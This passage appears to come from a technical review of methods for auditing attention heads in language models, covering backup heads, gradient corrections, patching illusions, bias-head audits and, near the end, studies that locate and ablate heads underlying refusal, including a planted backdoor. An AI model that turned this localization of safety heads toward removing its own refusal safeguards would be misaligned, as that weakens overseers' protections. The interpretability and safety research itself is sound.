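The combined search is still poor at finding dormant backups. Denoising copies a component's output from the clean run, where a dormant backup writes almost nothing, so copying that output restores almost nothing. The search is better suited to finding duplicates in a true OR structure, where each sender writes the answer even while the other is working. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the search cannot identify other kinds of logic, such as XOR.

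### Corrected gradients

Redundancy can also occur inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.49 to each of two tokens carrying the same information and 0.02 to an unrelated token. Lowering the first token's attention score moves most of its weight to the second, so the head's output barely changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. They derive the gradient for the score a_j as

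∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

where s_k is the attention weight on token k and g_k is the gradient of the output z with respect to that weight. If g is 1 for the two matching tokens and 0 for the third, the gradient is 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098, although removing both tokens would take away everything the head contributes.

Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), makes three changes to the backward pass:

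- It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. At a temperature of 2, the third token's weight rises from 0.02 to 0.09, and the product in the example rises from 0.0098 to 0.042.
- It treats the normalization scale as fixed.
- It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query of 12 and a key of 15 both come from one input, setting the input to zero removes their product of 180, but an ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 360.

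GIM takes about as much compute as EAP. On the MIB benchmark, its average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but the two scored about the same on CMD. Of GIM's three changes, the temperature change seems to contribute least. When Edin and colleagues used GIM to score input tokens, removing that change usually made little difference, while removing either of the others often made the results much worse.

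The temperature change assumes that anything affecting one of the matching attention scores affects them all, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. GIM also does not correct for a backup in a different head that stays inactive until the first head fails.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes another correction, which adds a second-order term to attribution patching for components whose estimates look unreliable. The method flagged 7% to 19% of components in three models and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%. The corrected estimate is closer to the effect of changing one component alone, but that effect is zero for a dormant backup, so a more accurate estimate would still not reveal it.

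### Removing components together

Joint ablation is the most direct way to search for redundancy, and it is practical for pairs of heads. At the speed Gong and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B, ablating all 523,776 pairs on 48 prompts would take about 26 hours on one GPU, and ablating all 178 million sets of three would take about a year. In GPT-2 small, the same search would take about three minutes for pairs and three hours for sets of three.

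An auditor who cannot test every set of candidates can remove them in blocks. Kramár and colleagues patch fixed groups of components, then look inside the groups with the largest effects. They designed this method to speed up ordinary patching, but an auditor could also use it after removing the primary set. Removing a block that contains two backups would reveal them even if each can compensate for the loss of the other.

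The table compares the compute needed for a model with 1,024 heads, three of them in the primary set. The gradient rows assume one ordinary backward pass for each set of scores.

| Search | Runs per prompt or pair | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 2,044 forward | The primary heads are known |
| Growth in attribution patching score | 2 forward, 2 backward | The primary set is known but there are too many candidates to ablate, as with neurons |
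| Noising and denoising with gradients | 2 forward, 2 backward | No primary set is known, but matched prompts are available |
| GIM | 2 forward, 1 backward | The initial ranking may underrate heads that read the same information from several tokens |
| Every pair of heads | 523,776 forward | The behaviour is important enough to justify about a day of compute |

On IOI, the growth in attribution patching score had an AUC of 0.911, so it is a reasonable first pass when CoAx would take too long.

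### When to stop searching

CoAx produces a ranking without a cut-off. An auditor can add the strongest candidates to S and repeat the search, reusing the single-ablation results from the first round. Unrelated heads in S make the ranking worse, so each candidate should pass a freezing test before the auditor adds it.

The clearest reason to stop searching for backups is that the behaviour has gone. If removing S lowers the logit difference to its level in the fully ablated model, or if refusals fall to a rate the auditor set beforehand, no remaining backup is sustaining the behaviour on those prompts. The auditor should also check performance on unrelated text, since removing enough heads will break any model.

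If the behaviour persists, something is still producing it, even when every candidate scores close to zero. In that case, the low scores are a reason to try removing blocks of components. By this standard, the search on GPT-2 small is unfinished, because about half of the logit difference remains after removing all eleven name movers and documented backups.

An auditor may instead want to know whether any remaining component has a large effect. To find out, the auditor can remove S and run Kramár and colleagues' random-subset test until the upper limit on the remaining components' effects falls below the smallest effect that would matter. Even then, the test can miss backups that cover for each other. If the budget runs out before the limit falls that far, the audit report should give the share of the behaviour that survived the last removal and describe the list of backups as incomplete.

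## Testing what a component does

An auditor can know which heads a behaviour depends on, including backups, without knowing what any of them does. If removing a head stops a model from answering "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?", the head might cause later layers to subtract, carry the digits forward, track the prompt's layout, or raise the logit of an answer the model has already computed. Ablation would damage the answer in all four cases. Kadem and Zheng add that one head can perform several functions depending on context, so a single ablation may disrupt several at once.

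### Four kinds of evidence for a role

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (June 2026), Philip Quirke separates four findings that researchers often treat as one. Quirke studied three instruction-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

| Finding | Test | Controls | What it leaves open |
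|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: removing the head does damage | Zero its output everywhere and measure the fall in the right answer's log-probability | The same ablation on other tasks; ablating random heads | Why the model needs the head |
| Decodability: information can be read from the head | Train a simple classifier to predict the task or operation from its output | Prompts with the same answer but a different operation; random heads | Whether the model uses the information |
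| Ablation reversal: restoring its output repairs the damage | Put back its original output on the same prompt | Restoring only the prompt positions, then only the answer positions | What the restored output carries |
| Cross-prompt transfer: its output carries the computation into another prompt | Copy its output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another | Source prompts with the target's operation or the target's answer; random changes of the same size | Whether it would work in other contexts |

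Controls can change the conclusion. Quirke's classifiers identified the kind of question 76% to 93% of the time from the combined outputs of five selected heads. But classifiers did at least as well with random heads from the same layers, so their accuracy did not distinguish the heads that mattered.

Restoring an ablated head's output at different token positions can rule out some roles for the head. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one head in layer 23 was important for arithmetic. Restoring its output at the answer positions repaired all the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired 2%. The model should select the operation as it processes the question, so this head is unlikely to be what selects it.

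### Clock times in Qwen

The five heads selected for the same model's clock-time questions are a better candidate for carrying out an operation. Ablating them lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), equivalent to cutting its probability to about 15% of its original value. On the other tasks, the loss was at most 0.486 nats, equivalent to a cut to about 62%. Restoring the leading head at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%, so the head matters mainly while the model processes the question.

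Suppose the target question is "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" and the source question is "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" If the head carries "addition", copying its output from the source to the target should transfer that operation and push the model's answer from 3:00 towards 7:00. When Quirke ran this kind of test, the source answer's log-probability rose by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4.

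That result looks like a success only without the control, in which the source and target required the same operation and differed only in context or wording. The patch could not have introduced a new operation there, yet the source answer still rose by 1.338, a factor of about 3.8.

If the head carried "addition", an addition prompt should have had more effect than a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. It had slightly less, so the result can be explained without an addition signal. Impossible answers and answers that merely fitted the format also rose, which suggests that the patch moved general features of the source prompt. This fits the head's location in the first layer, where it could pass on a word such as "after" but not a decision computed earlier.

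The head may still carry some information about the operation, since a broad effect could hide a weak specific one. Quirke reports how far the source answer gained on the correct answer for the addition patch (1.489) but not for the control. Comparing the two would test more directly whether the patch makes the model switch operations.

Other heads that passed the first three tests also failed to transfer.

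| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in source answer's log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moved about as much |

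Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, using 25 questions per task. The head results are mostly single estimates without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. Even if it is, the addition claim would still lack support, because it requires the patch to outperform the control.

A larger problem is that the positive controls only partly match the case tested. In one control, a direction in Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800, but only when the prompt left the task unspecified. When the prompt asked for the opposite, success stayed at zero. In the other, Quirke trained a tiny transformer on addition and subtraction three times, and one of the three models formed a compact signal for the operation. Changing that signal overrode the prompt's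 instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control.

Neither control involved the output of a single head in a real model, so a result of +0.001 may mean that the test cannot detect what the head carries. This objection applies less to the clock-time result, because the patch clearly had an effect and the control had a larger one.

Quirke's later experiments include confidence intervals. On prompts such as (a + b) × c, a classifier could easily identify from Qwen's residual stream whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Adding the direction that separates the two never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true rate each way is below 10.9% with 95% confidence. This rules out a large effect for that direction at that layer, but the model could still use a signal stored elsewhere.

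### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A transfer test can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined patches that copy an activation along only one direction instead of replacing all of it. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

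Nothing reads h₁. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

- The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5.
- Along the chosen direction, the two states differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂.
- The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

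The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch does not change h₃. The patch takes from h₁ the difference between the inputs and uses it to activate h₂. h₁ has no influence on the output, and h₂ is dormant on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The layer 8 MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the name position to avoid, and the name movers, but it contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the model no longer favours either name on average.

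| Location | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction, minus the part that later components cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction fails two checks. Patching the whole MLP does not reproduce the direction's effect, and removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the MLP's output eliminates most of the effect. Such directions are easy to find because the MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 activations to 768 values, so at least three quarters of the dimensions do not affect the output. The team found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction passes both checks and closely matches the direction that most affects the name movers' attention.

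Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a part that those layers ignore. When they applied the removal check to h₃ in the toy network, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject the one unit that the network uses to compute its output.

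That calculation removes part of the direction and leaves it shorter. Rescaling it to its full length, as in an ordinary patch, makes the output 5 again, and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because in a network with a single output, removing the unread part always leaves a direction along the same line. The toy network therefore illustrates the problem well but cannot test whether the check works.

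Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they count as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch could halve the logit difference by lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, which would not change the model's behaviour. On IOI, however, the average difference is about 3.5 logits, so 46.7% of it is roughly 1.6 logits, which is substantial for one component. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may not have generalized to other facts.

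Both teams agree that GPT-2 small does not normally carry the position signal in its layer 8 MLP. An auditor who relied only on the learned direction would have concluded that it does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of an activation can have more effect than the whole. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For the layer 8 MLP, the whole has an effect of −8% and the part 46.7%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

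Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state just before the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the network's own effect, most of the excess at that point disappeared across fourteen models. By their standard, even the residual-stream direction in the table overshoots, at 140.7% against 123.6%. An auditor should report the effect of patching the whole activation next to that of any learned direction, and not count the excess as evidence that the direction has a role in the network.

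Researchers can also mislabel what a patch changes, even when it works through an ordinary pathway. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested three explanations of how models choose a pronoun for someone mentioned earlier: retrieving the pronoun the text used for that person, repeating the most recent pronoun, or using the one stereotypically associated with the person's job. DAS found a set of directions for each explanation, and patching each set changed predictions.

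They then tested each set of directions on data designed to isolate each explanation. The recency directions were distinct, but the retrieval and stereotype directions overlapped. In Qwen2.5-7B, the retrieval directions scored 0.94 on the data meant to isolate stereotype, while the stereotype directions scored 0.81. Someone who tested only one of these explanations might have reported it with confidence, without finding the overlap.

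### Simplified explanations that fail on new inputs

A role label simplifies what a head does and may hold only for inputs like those the analyst studied. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this by replacing parts of a model with simplified versions and comparing the predictions of the original and simplified models.

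Researchers trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. A head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. They simplified this head's queries and keys by keeping only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

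The simplified head seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths. Coarse information is enough when few brackets compete for attention. A method that keeps the largest sources of variation will discard a feature that varies little in the sample, even though that feature may be essential on unusual inputs.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its top-scoring bracket, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting. An auditor relying on the simplified model would overestimate the original's performance at unseen depths.

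The same problem appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplifying one head, which appears to copy repeated words, left 75% of the model's correct predictions of such words unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in other programming languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, so changing the input does not always reveal the simplification's errors. These models are small, and the team simplified one head at a time. Fitting the simplification on more varied inputs might also close some of the gaps.

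To test a head labelled "copies the repeated name", an auditor could replace its output with what the label implies and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same. The prompts should include templates that the analyst did not use to choose the label, as they should when testing a circuit.

### Function vectors

Some internal states do carry a task from one prompt to another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such states from prompts that demonstrate a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Their method has four steps:

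1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate anything. Run the model on these prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
3. Score the head by how much this raises the right answer's probability, averaged over many tasks.
4. Take the highest-scoring heads and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

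In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, each vector was built from only ten of the 448 attention heads. Adding the vectors to the residual stream on prompts that contained a single word and no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples.

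The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J answered with an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it. An internal state can therefore sometimes override the prompt, although Quirke's comparison vector did not do so in Qwen.

Vectors of this kind often still work when the prompt is reworded. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 4,032 transfers between prompt templates across 12 tasks and six models. For the strongest tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by less than 0.10 on a new template, although these results use the best layer and strength for each vector. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the model's own output matrix could not recover the answer from any intermediate layer. A small trained network could recover it in five of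 those ten. Transfer therefore does not require decodability, and failing to read something from a state does not show that the state is inactive.

A successful transfer does not show exactly what information the vector carries. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when they come from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, they added antonym vectors to a prompt about the word "salty". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

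Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept, regardless of format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, though they usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. These heads barely overlapped with the ones used for function vectors. The heads that most affect an answer may therefore not be the ones that represent the concept most consistently.

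Transfer can also fail because the analyst intervened in the wrong place. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tended to work only when taken from the colon just before each answer. The researchers could not get them to work in Gemma 3 when the prompt contained no examples.

### When to require transfer

If an auditor claims that a head's output carries something, such as an operation or a name's position, it is fair to test whether that thing transfers when the output is moved to another prompt. This is the wrong test for claims about what a head does to its input. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so moving its output to another prompt moves the name but not the ability to copy. That ability is in the head's weights, and an auditor can test it by changing the name in the original prompt and checking whether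 the head's output changes to match.

A signal whose meaning depends on context can still transfer between suitable prompts. "Avoid the first name" means nothing in a sentence without names, but where there were names, reversing the S-inhibition heads' position signal was enough to make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong one. The two prompts in each of Quirke's main pairs already shared a template, answer format and candidate answers, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain the failures.

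Patching one head may fail to change the answer because other heads compete with it. The word "before" is still in the target prompt, and every other head can read it. The signal may also be spread across too many heads for any one of them to change the answer. Wu and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction on each layer 8 head in GPT-2 small, and none could switch the name position on its own. Together, heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, switched it on less than 20% of prompts, while the attention layer's combined output did so on about 48%. An auditor should therefore patch the whole group before rejecting a claim about a head's role, and record changes in the logits as well as changed answers.

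| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The head tells later layers to add | Copy its output into a prompt that asks for subtraction | A source that also asks for subtraction has as much effect |
| The head copies the name it attends to | Change the name and examine what the head writes | It promotes a different name |
| The head signals which of two names to avoid | Transfer its output between two-name sentences with opposite name orders | The preferred name does not change, even when the whole group is patched |

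The auditor should decide which contexts a claim covers before running the test. Otherwise, they can explain away any failure by saying that the component's role depends on context. For the clock-time head in Qwen, the evidence supports the modest claim that the model depends on the head while reading time questions and that the head's output carries broad information about the prompt.

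## Auditing heads linked to refusal and bias

Most of the behaviours in earlier examples have a right answer, such as a name or a verb form. Refusal and bias appear in free-form replies, so someone has to decide which replies count as refusals or as biased. That decision can affect which heads an analyst selects and whether removing them seems to work.

### The DiffHeads method

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, asked eight models questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." Asking the models to think step by step instead of answering directly cut the share of unfair replies by 62% to 92%. The team proposed that a few "bias heads" drive the direct answers and stay mostly inactive during step-by-step reasoning.

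DiffHeads identifies heads that score highly on unfair replies but not on fair ones, and zeroes their outputs. When the models answered directly, this reduced the share of unfair replies from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When random heads were zeroed instead, the share was 68.1% in Llama and 27.7% in Qwen.

Another language model judged fairness, and its instructions counted a refusal to choose as fair. Any change that made a model refuse more often would therefore lower the measured bias. When one reply stated that research shows women are more likely to take on caregiving roles, the judge marked it as unfair because it favoured one of the two options.

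In a preliminary test on Qwen, masking the supposed bias heads changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points, compared with 2 for "fair" heads. Han and colleagues plotted only the absolute change, but their text describes it as an increase, whereas masking heads that cause bias should have lowered the rate.

### What the head score measures

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, rebuilt DiffHeads on the same two models. The score for head h is

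S_h = (1/|R|) Σ_r [o_r · v]₊²

where R is the set of reply tokens, o_r is the vector the head writes at token r, and v is a reference vector of length 1, averaged from the model's internal state over the first eight reply tokens. The brackets turn negative values into 0. If the dot products at three tokens are 2, −1 and 1, the score is (4 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.67.

Fairness enters the analysis only through the labels on the replies, since the formula has no term for it. Alam scored the heads separately on fair and unfair replies, standardized the scores within each layer, and took the top 20 heads for each label. In both models, ten heads were on the unfair list but not on the fair one.

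The labels could also reflect the length of the reply, since choosing a group takes few words and declining usually takes more. Qwen's unfair replies averaged 35 tokens and its fair ones 105. Alam regrouped the same scores by reply length, ignoring fairness, and compared the resulting map of heads with the original. The two maps correlated at −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama, so the heads that scored higher on unfair replies were largely the ones that scored lower on long replies. Four further checks also suggested that the scores reflected length.

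Alam predicted that reply length would explain the scores, then tested this on Qwen. He kept the ten heads fixed while the model answered the same 60 questions under four prompts. Two were the original prompts, one asked for a detailed explanation, and one asked for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair replies and short fair ones, which the original data lacked.

| Prompt | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfair label |
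|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

The score always correlates positively with the label, but its correlation with length changes sign between prompts. With the short-sentence prompt, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score. This is weak evidence on its own, because those replies averaged ten tokens and hardly varied in length, but the score still varied and followed the label. A simple effect of length also wouldn't explain why scores tended to be high for both the shortest replies and the longest (about 384 tokens, from the step-by-step prompt), but low for the detailed explanations in between (about 165 tokens).

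Differences between the four prompts explained 64% of the variance in the score across all replies. Length and the fairness label together explained 52%, and adding the prompt raised this to 78%. The prompts differ in wording, instruction position and reply format, so the experiment does not show which of these matters.

Ruling out length as an explanation does not show that the heads encode bias. With the short-sentence prompt, 59 of 60 replies were either labelled unfair and named a social group or labelled fair and named none, a correlation of 0.95. This overlap is partly by definition, because Alam's labelling rules use the presence of a group's name to help decide whether a reply is unfair. Of the 13 fair replies, 12 named no group, using phrases such as "not determined by gender". A head that helps write the word "women" could therefore get the same score as a head that makes the model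 prejudiced. Alam measured this overlap only for the short-sentence prompt, and it may be weaker where refusals have room to name both groups.

### Removing the supposed bias heads

The DiffHeads paper does not specify which layer the reference vector v comes from. Alam tried both the final layer and each head's own layer. The two choices gave mostly different sets of heads, and Alam tested each set on 80 new questions.

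| Model and source of v | Unfair share before | Unfair share after | Unclassifiable replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Qwen, own layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama, own layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

Only the last set seemed to reduce bias, and it did so by breaking the model's output. Alam's rules could not classify 25 of the 80 replies, so the 0.582 is 32 unfair replies out of the remaining 55. Counting the broken replies as "not unfair" would have lowered the rate to 32 / 80, or 0.40. Alam excluded this result after making that mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

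Broken text can also be counted as fair. On an earlier set of 100 questions, removing one random set of heads changed 19 of Qwen's replies from unfair to fair. Fourteen of the 19 contained faults such as repeated words ("People from the the north"), and the effect disappeared when Alam excluded every faulty reply.

Alam compared the selected heads with ten random sets from the same layers of each model. Among the random sets that broke no more than 20% of the replies, the unfair share ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 on Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 on Llama. The selected sets that Alam could fairly compare with these fell well inside both ranges. On Qwen, one random set eliminated all 19 refusals, while two others each added eight. Either of those two would have looked like a successful debiasing method to an analyst who happened to select it. Comparing DiffHeads with a single random set could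 have made it look good or bad by luck.

As a positive control, Alam removed heads that ranked highly for fair replies but not for unfair ones. Because "fair" here means declining to choose, removing these heads should reduce refusals. Across two such sets of heads in each model, 45 fair replies became unfair and only one unfair reply became fair, so the experiment could detect an effect of this size.

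The control is less convincing as evidence that the score finds refusal heads. On Qwen, each control set turned eight refusals into choices, but three of the random sets turned at least twelve. One of the supposed bias sets also turned eight refusals into choices and turned no choices into refusals, the opposite of what we would expect from a bias set. The evidence is better on Llama, where the control set that Alam compared with random sets raised the unfair share higher than any of them did.

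The prompt had a much larger effect than any selected set of heads. Alam's questions included an instruction to play a character, and removing it lowered Qwen's share of unfair answers from 0.967 to 0.180 on 61 questions.

The audit shows that the published evidence for DiffHeads is insufficient, but it does not refute DiffHeads, because Alam had to guess several settings and used far fewer questions. Han and colleagues checked that the masked models could still code, do maths and answer general questions, and accuracy on these tasks fell by up to 6.7 points. They did not report how often the replies to the bias questions were refusals or broken text.

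### ROBIN and paired sentences

A method can avoid differences in reply length by not asking for replies. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, used 1,584 pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered pronouns. The method, ROBIN, ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss on the pronoun responds to their attention weights. In each of the top 20 heads, it finds the four directions in which the output changes most when the pronoun changes, and removes only those:

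x′ = x − VᵀVx

where x is the head's output and the rows of V are the four directions.

| | DiffHeads | Alam's audit | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | The same two, compressed to 4 bits | BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 |
| Data | 2,516 questions | 60 questions to find heads, 80 to test them | 1,584 sentence pairs |
| Measure of bias | Replies that a language model judges unfair | Replies that written rules label unfair | Difference between the two pronouns' probabilities |
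| Intervention | Zero whole heads | Zero ten heads | Remove four directions from each of 20 heads |

ROBIN reduced the average gap between the pronouns' probabilities on all four models, from 46.0 to 19.1 points on BERT and from 15.3 to 9.8 on GPT-2. It also did less damage than zeroing whole heads. GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better, rose from 71.4 to 75.6 with ROBIN and to 96.3 with zeroing.

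However, the gap can shrink without any change in the model's preference. If "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2, the gap is 40 points. Dividing both probabilities by ten reduces the gap to 4 points, but "he" is still three times as likely. The perplexity results make general damage unlikely but do not rule out a narrower loss of confidence about pronouns. The ranking has a similar weakness because it averages the gradients from both versions of each sentence without comparing them, so a head that simply helps predict pronouns would score highly.

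Jahan used the same benchmark to rank the heads, estimate the directions and measure the result. On StereoSet, a separate benchmark where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, all four models' scores moved slightly further from 50. Jahan does not claim a causal explanation of bias, and fairly describes ROBIN as offering candidate locations and a measurable intervention.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

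In a *Circuits Updates* note, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a safety behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku in more detail. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is about what guessing would give, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong option.

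Goel and colleagues considered three explanations, using features that a separate dictionary model had extracted from the activations:

- The model might no longer recognize the right answer. But in about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option.
- A late component might reverse the answer after the attention heads had selected it. But the heads themselves often attended more to the wrong option.
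- Something might interfere with the heads' attention. The evidence supported this explanation.

If a head's query and key are each a sum of features, its attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. Normally, a "need an answer" feature in the query and a "correct answer" feature in the key together raise the score of the right option. Under harm pressure, the query also contains a "refuse and redirect" feature, which combines with "harm detection" features in the key to lower that score.

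Suppose the first pair adds 3 to the right option's score, and the second subtracts 4 from the right option's score and 1 from the wrong one's. Both options then score −1, so the head's scores don't distinguish them. Without the refusal feature, the right option would score 3 and the wrong one 0.

In the real model, the pair of refusal and harm features lay 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The second result is good evidence that the effect acts through attention.

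Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. This account predicts that weakening the feature on the right option should also help, but it did not do so consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over many layers and features, and ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The random pairs were a baseline for the interaction but not for the intervention, so it would also help to know what suppressing a random feature does.

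### Attributing refusal to heads

He and colleagues' certified claims about refusal concerned directions in the residual stream, not heads. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for heads that affect refusal. They disabled heads one at a time and measured how much the model's response to harmful requests changed. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a few heads had a large effect and most had almost none.

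The list of important heads depended on how Zhou and colleagues disabled them. Two methods, making a head attend evenly to all tokens and shrinking its output, gave top-ten lists with little overlap. They also acknowledge that redundancy may make some safety heads look unimportant, as self-repair would. When they removed larger groups of heads, the model began to write nonsense, which their evaluation counted as harmless, so the model appeared to become safer again.

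In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how strongly their outputs aligned with a refusal direction. The heads they identified as important were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found theirs mainly in early ones. After heavy ablation, one model responded to up to 46% of harmful requests with vague statements that it was not sure what the user meant. Huang and colleagues warn that this reflects confusion, not a recovery of safety.

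Their score does not distinguish heads whose output points towards refusal from heads whose output points away from it, and both kinds exist. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. Weakening about 3% of these heads reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%.

Heads may also be the wrong components to audit. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained masks to find the parts of two models responsible for safety behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mask over neurons alone affected refusal about as much as one over heads and neurons together, while a mask over heads alone affected it much less. One version of their method also seemed to eliminate a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, but the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from about 72% to zero.

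To keep refusal from depending on a small group of heads, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while randomly switching off half the heads. Removing the highest-ranked heads afterwards did much less damage to safety, and most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two points. Only a developer can train a model this way, and an auditor who then removes one head at a time may find no refusal heads even though refusal works well.

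### Checks that would catch these errors

Most of these checks take little extra compute. Alam saved every head's score on every reply, so testing another explanation often took only arithmetic. The whole study used an estimated 40 hours or less on one modest GPU. That includes two runs Alam discarded because the code had silently stopped masking the heads, a bug that looked exactly like a finding of no effect.

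| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| A score follows the prompt or another surface property | Sort the saved scores by that property, then vary it experimentally with the heads fixed |
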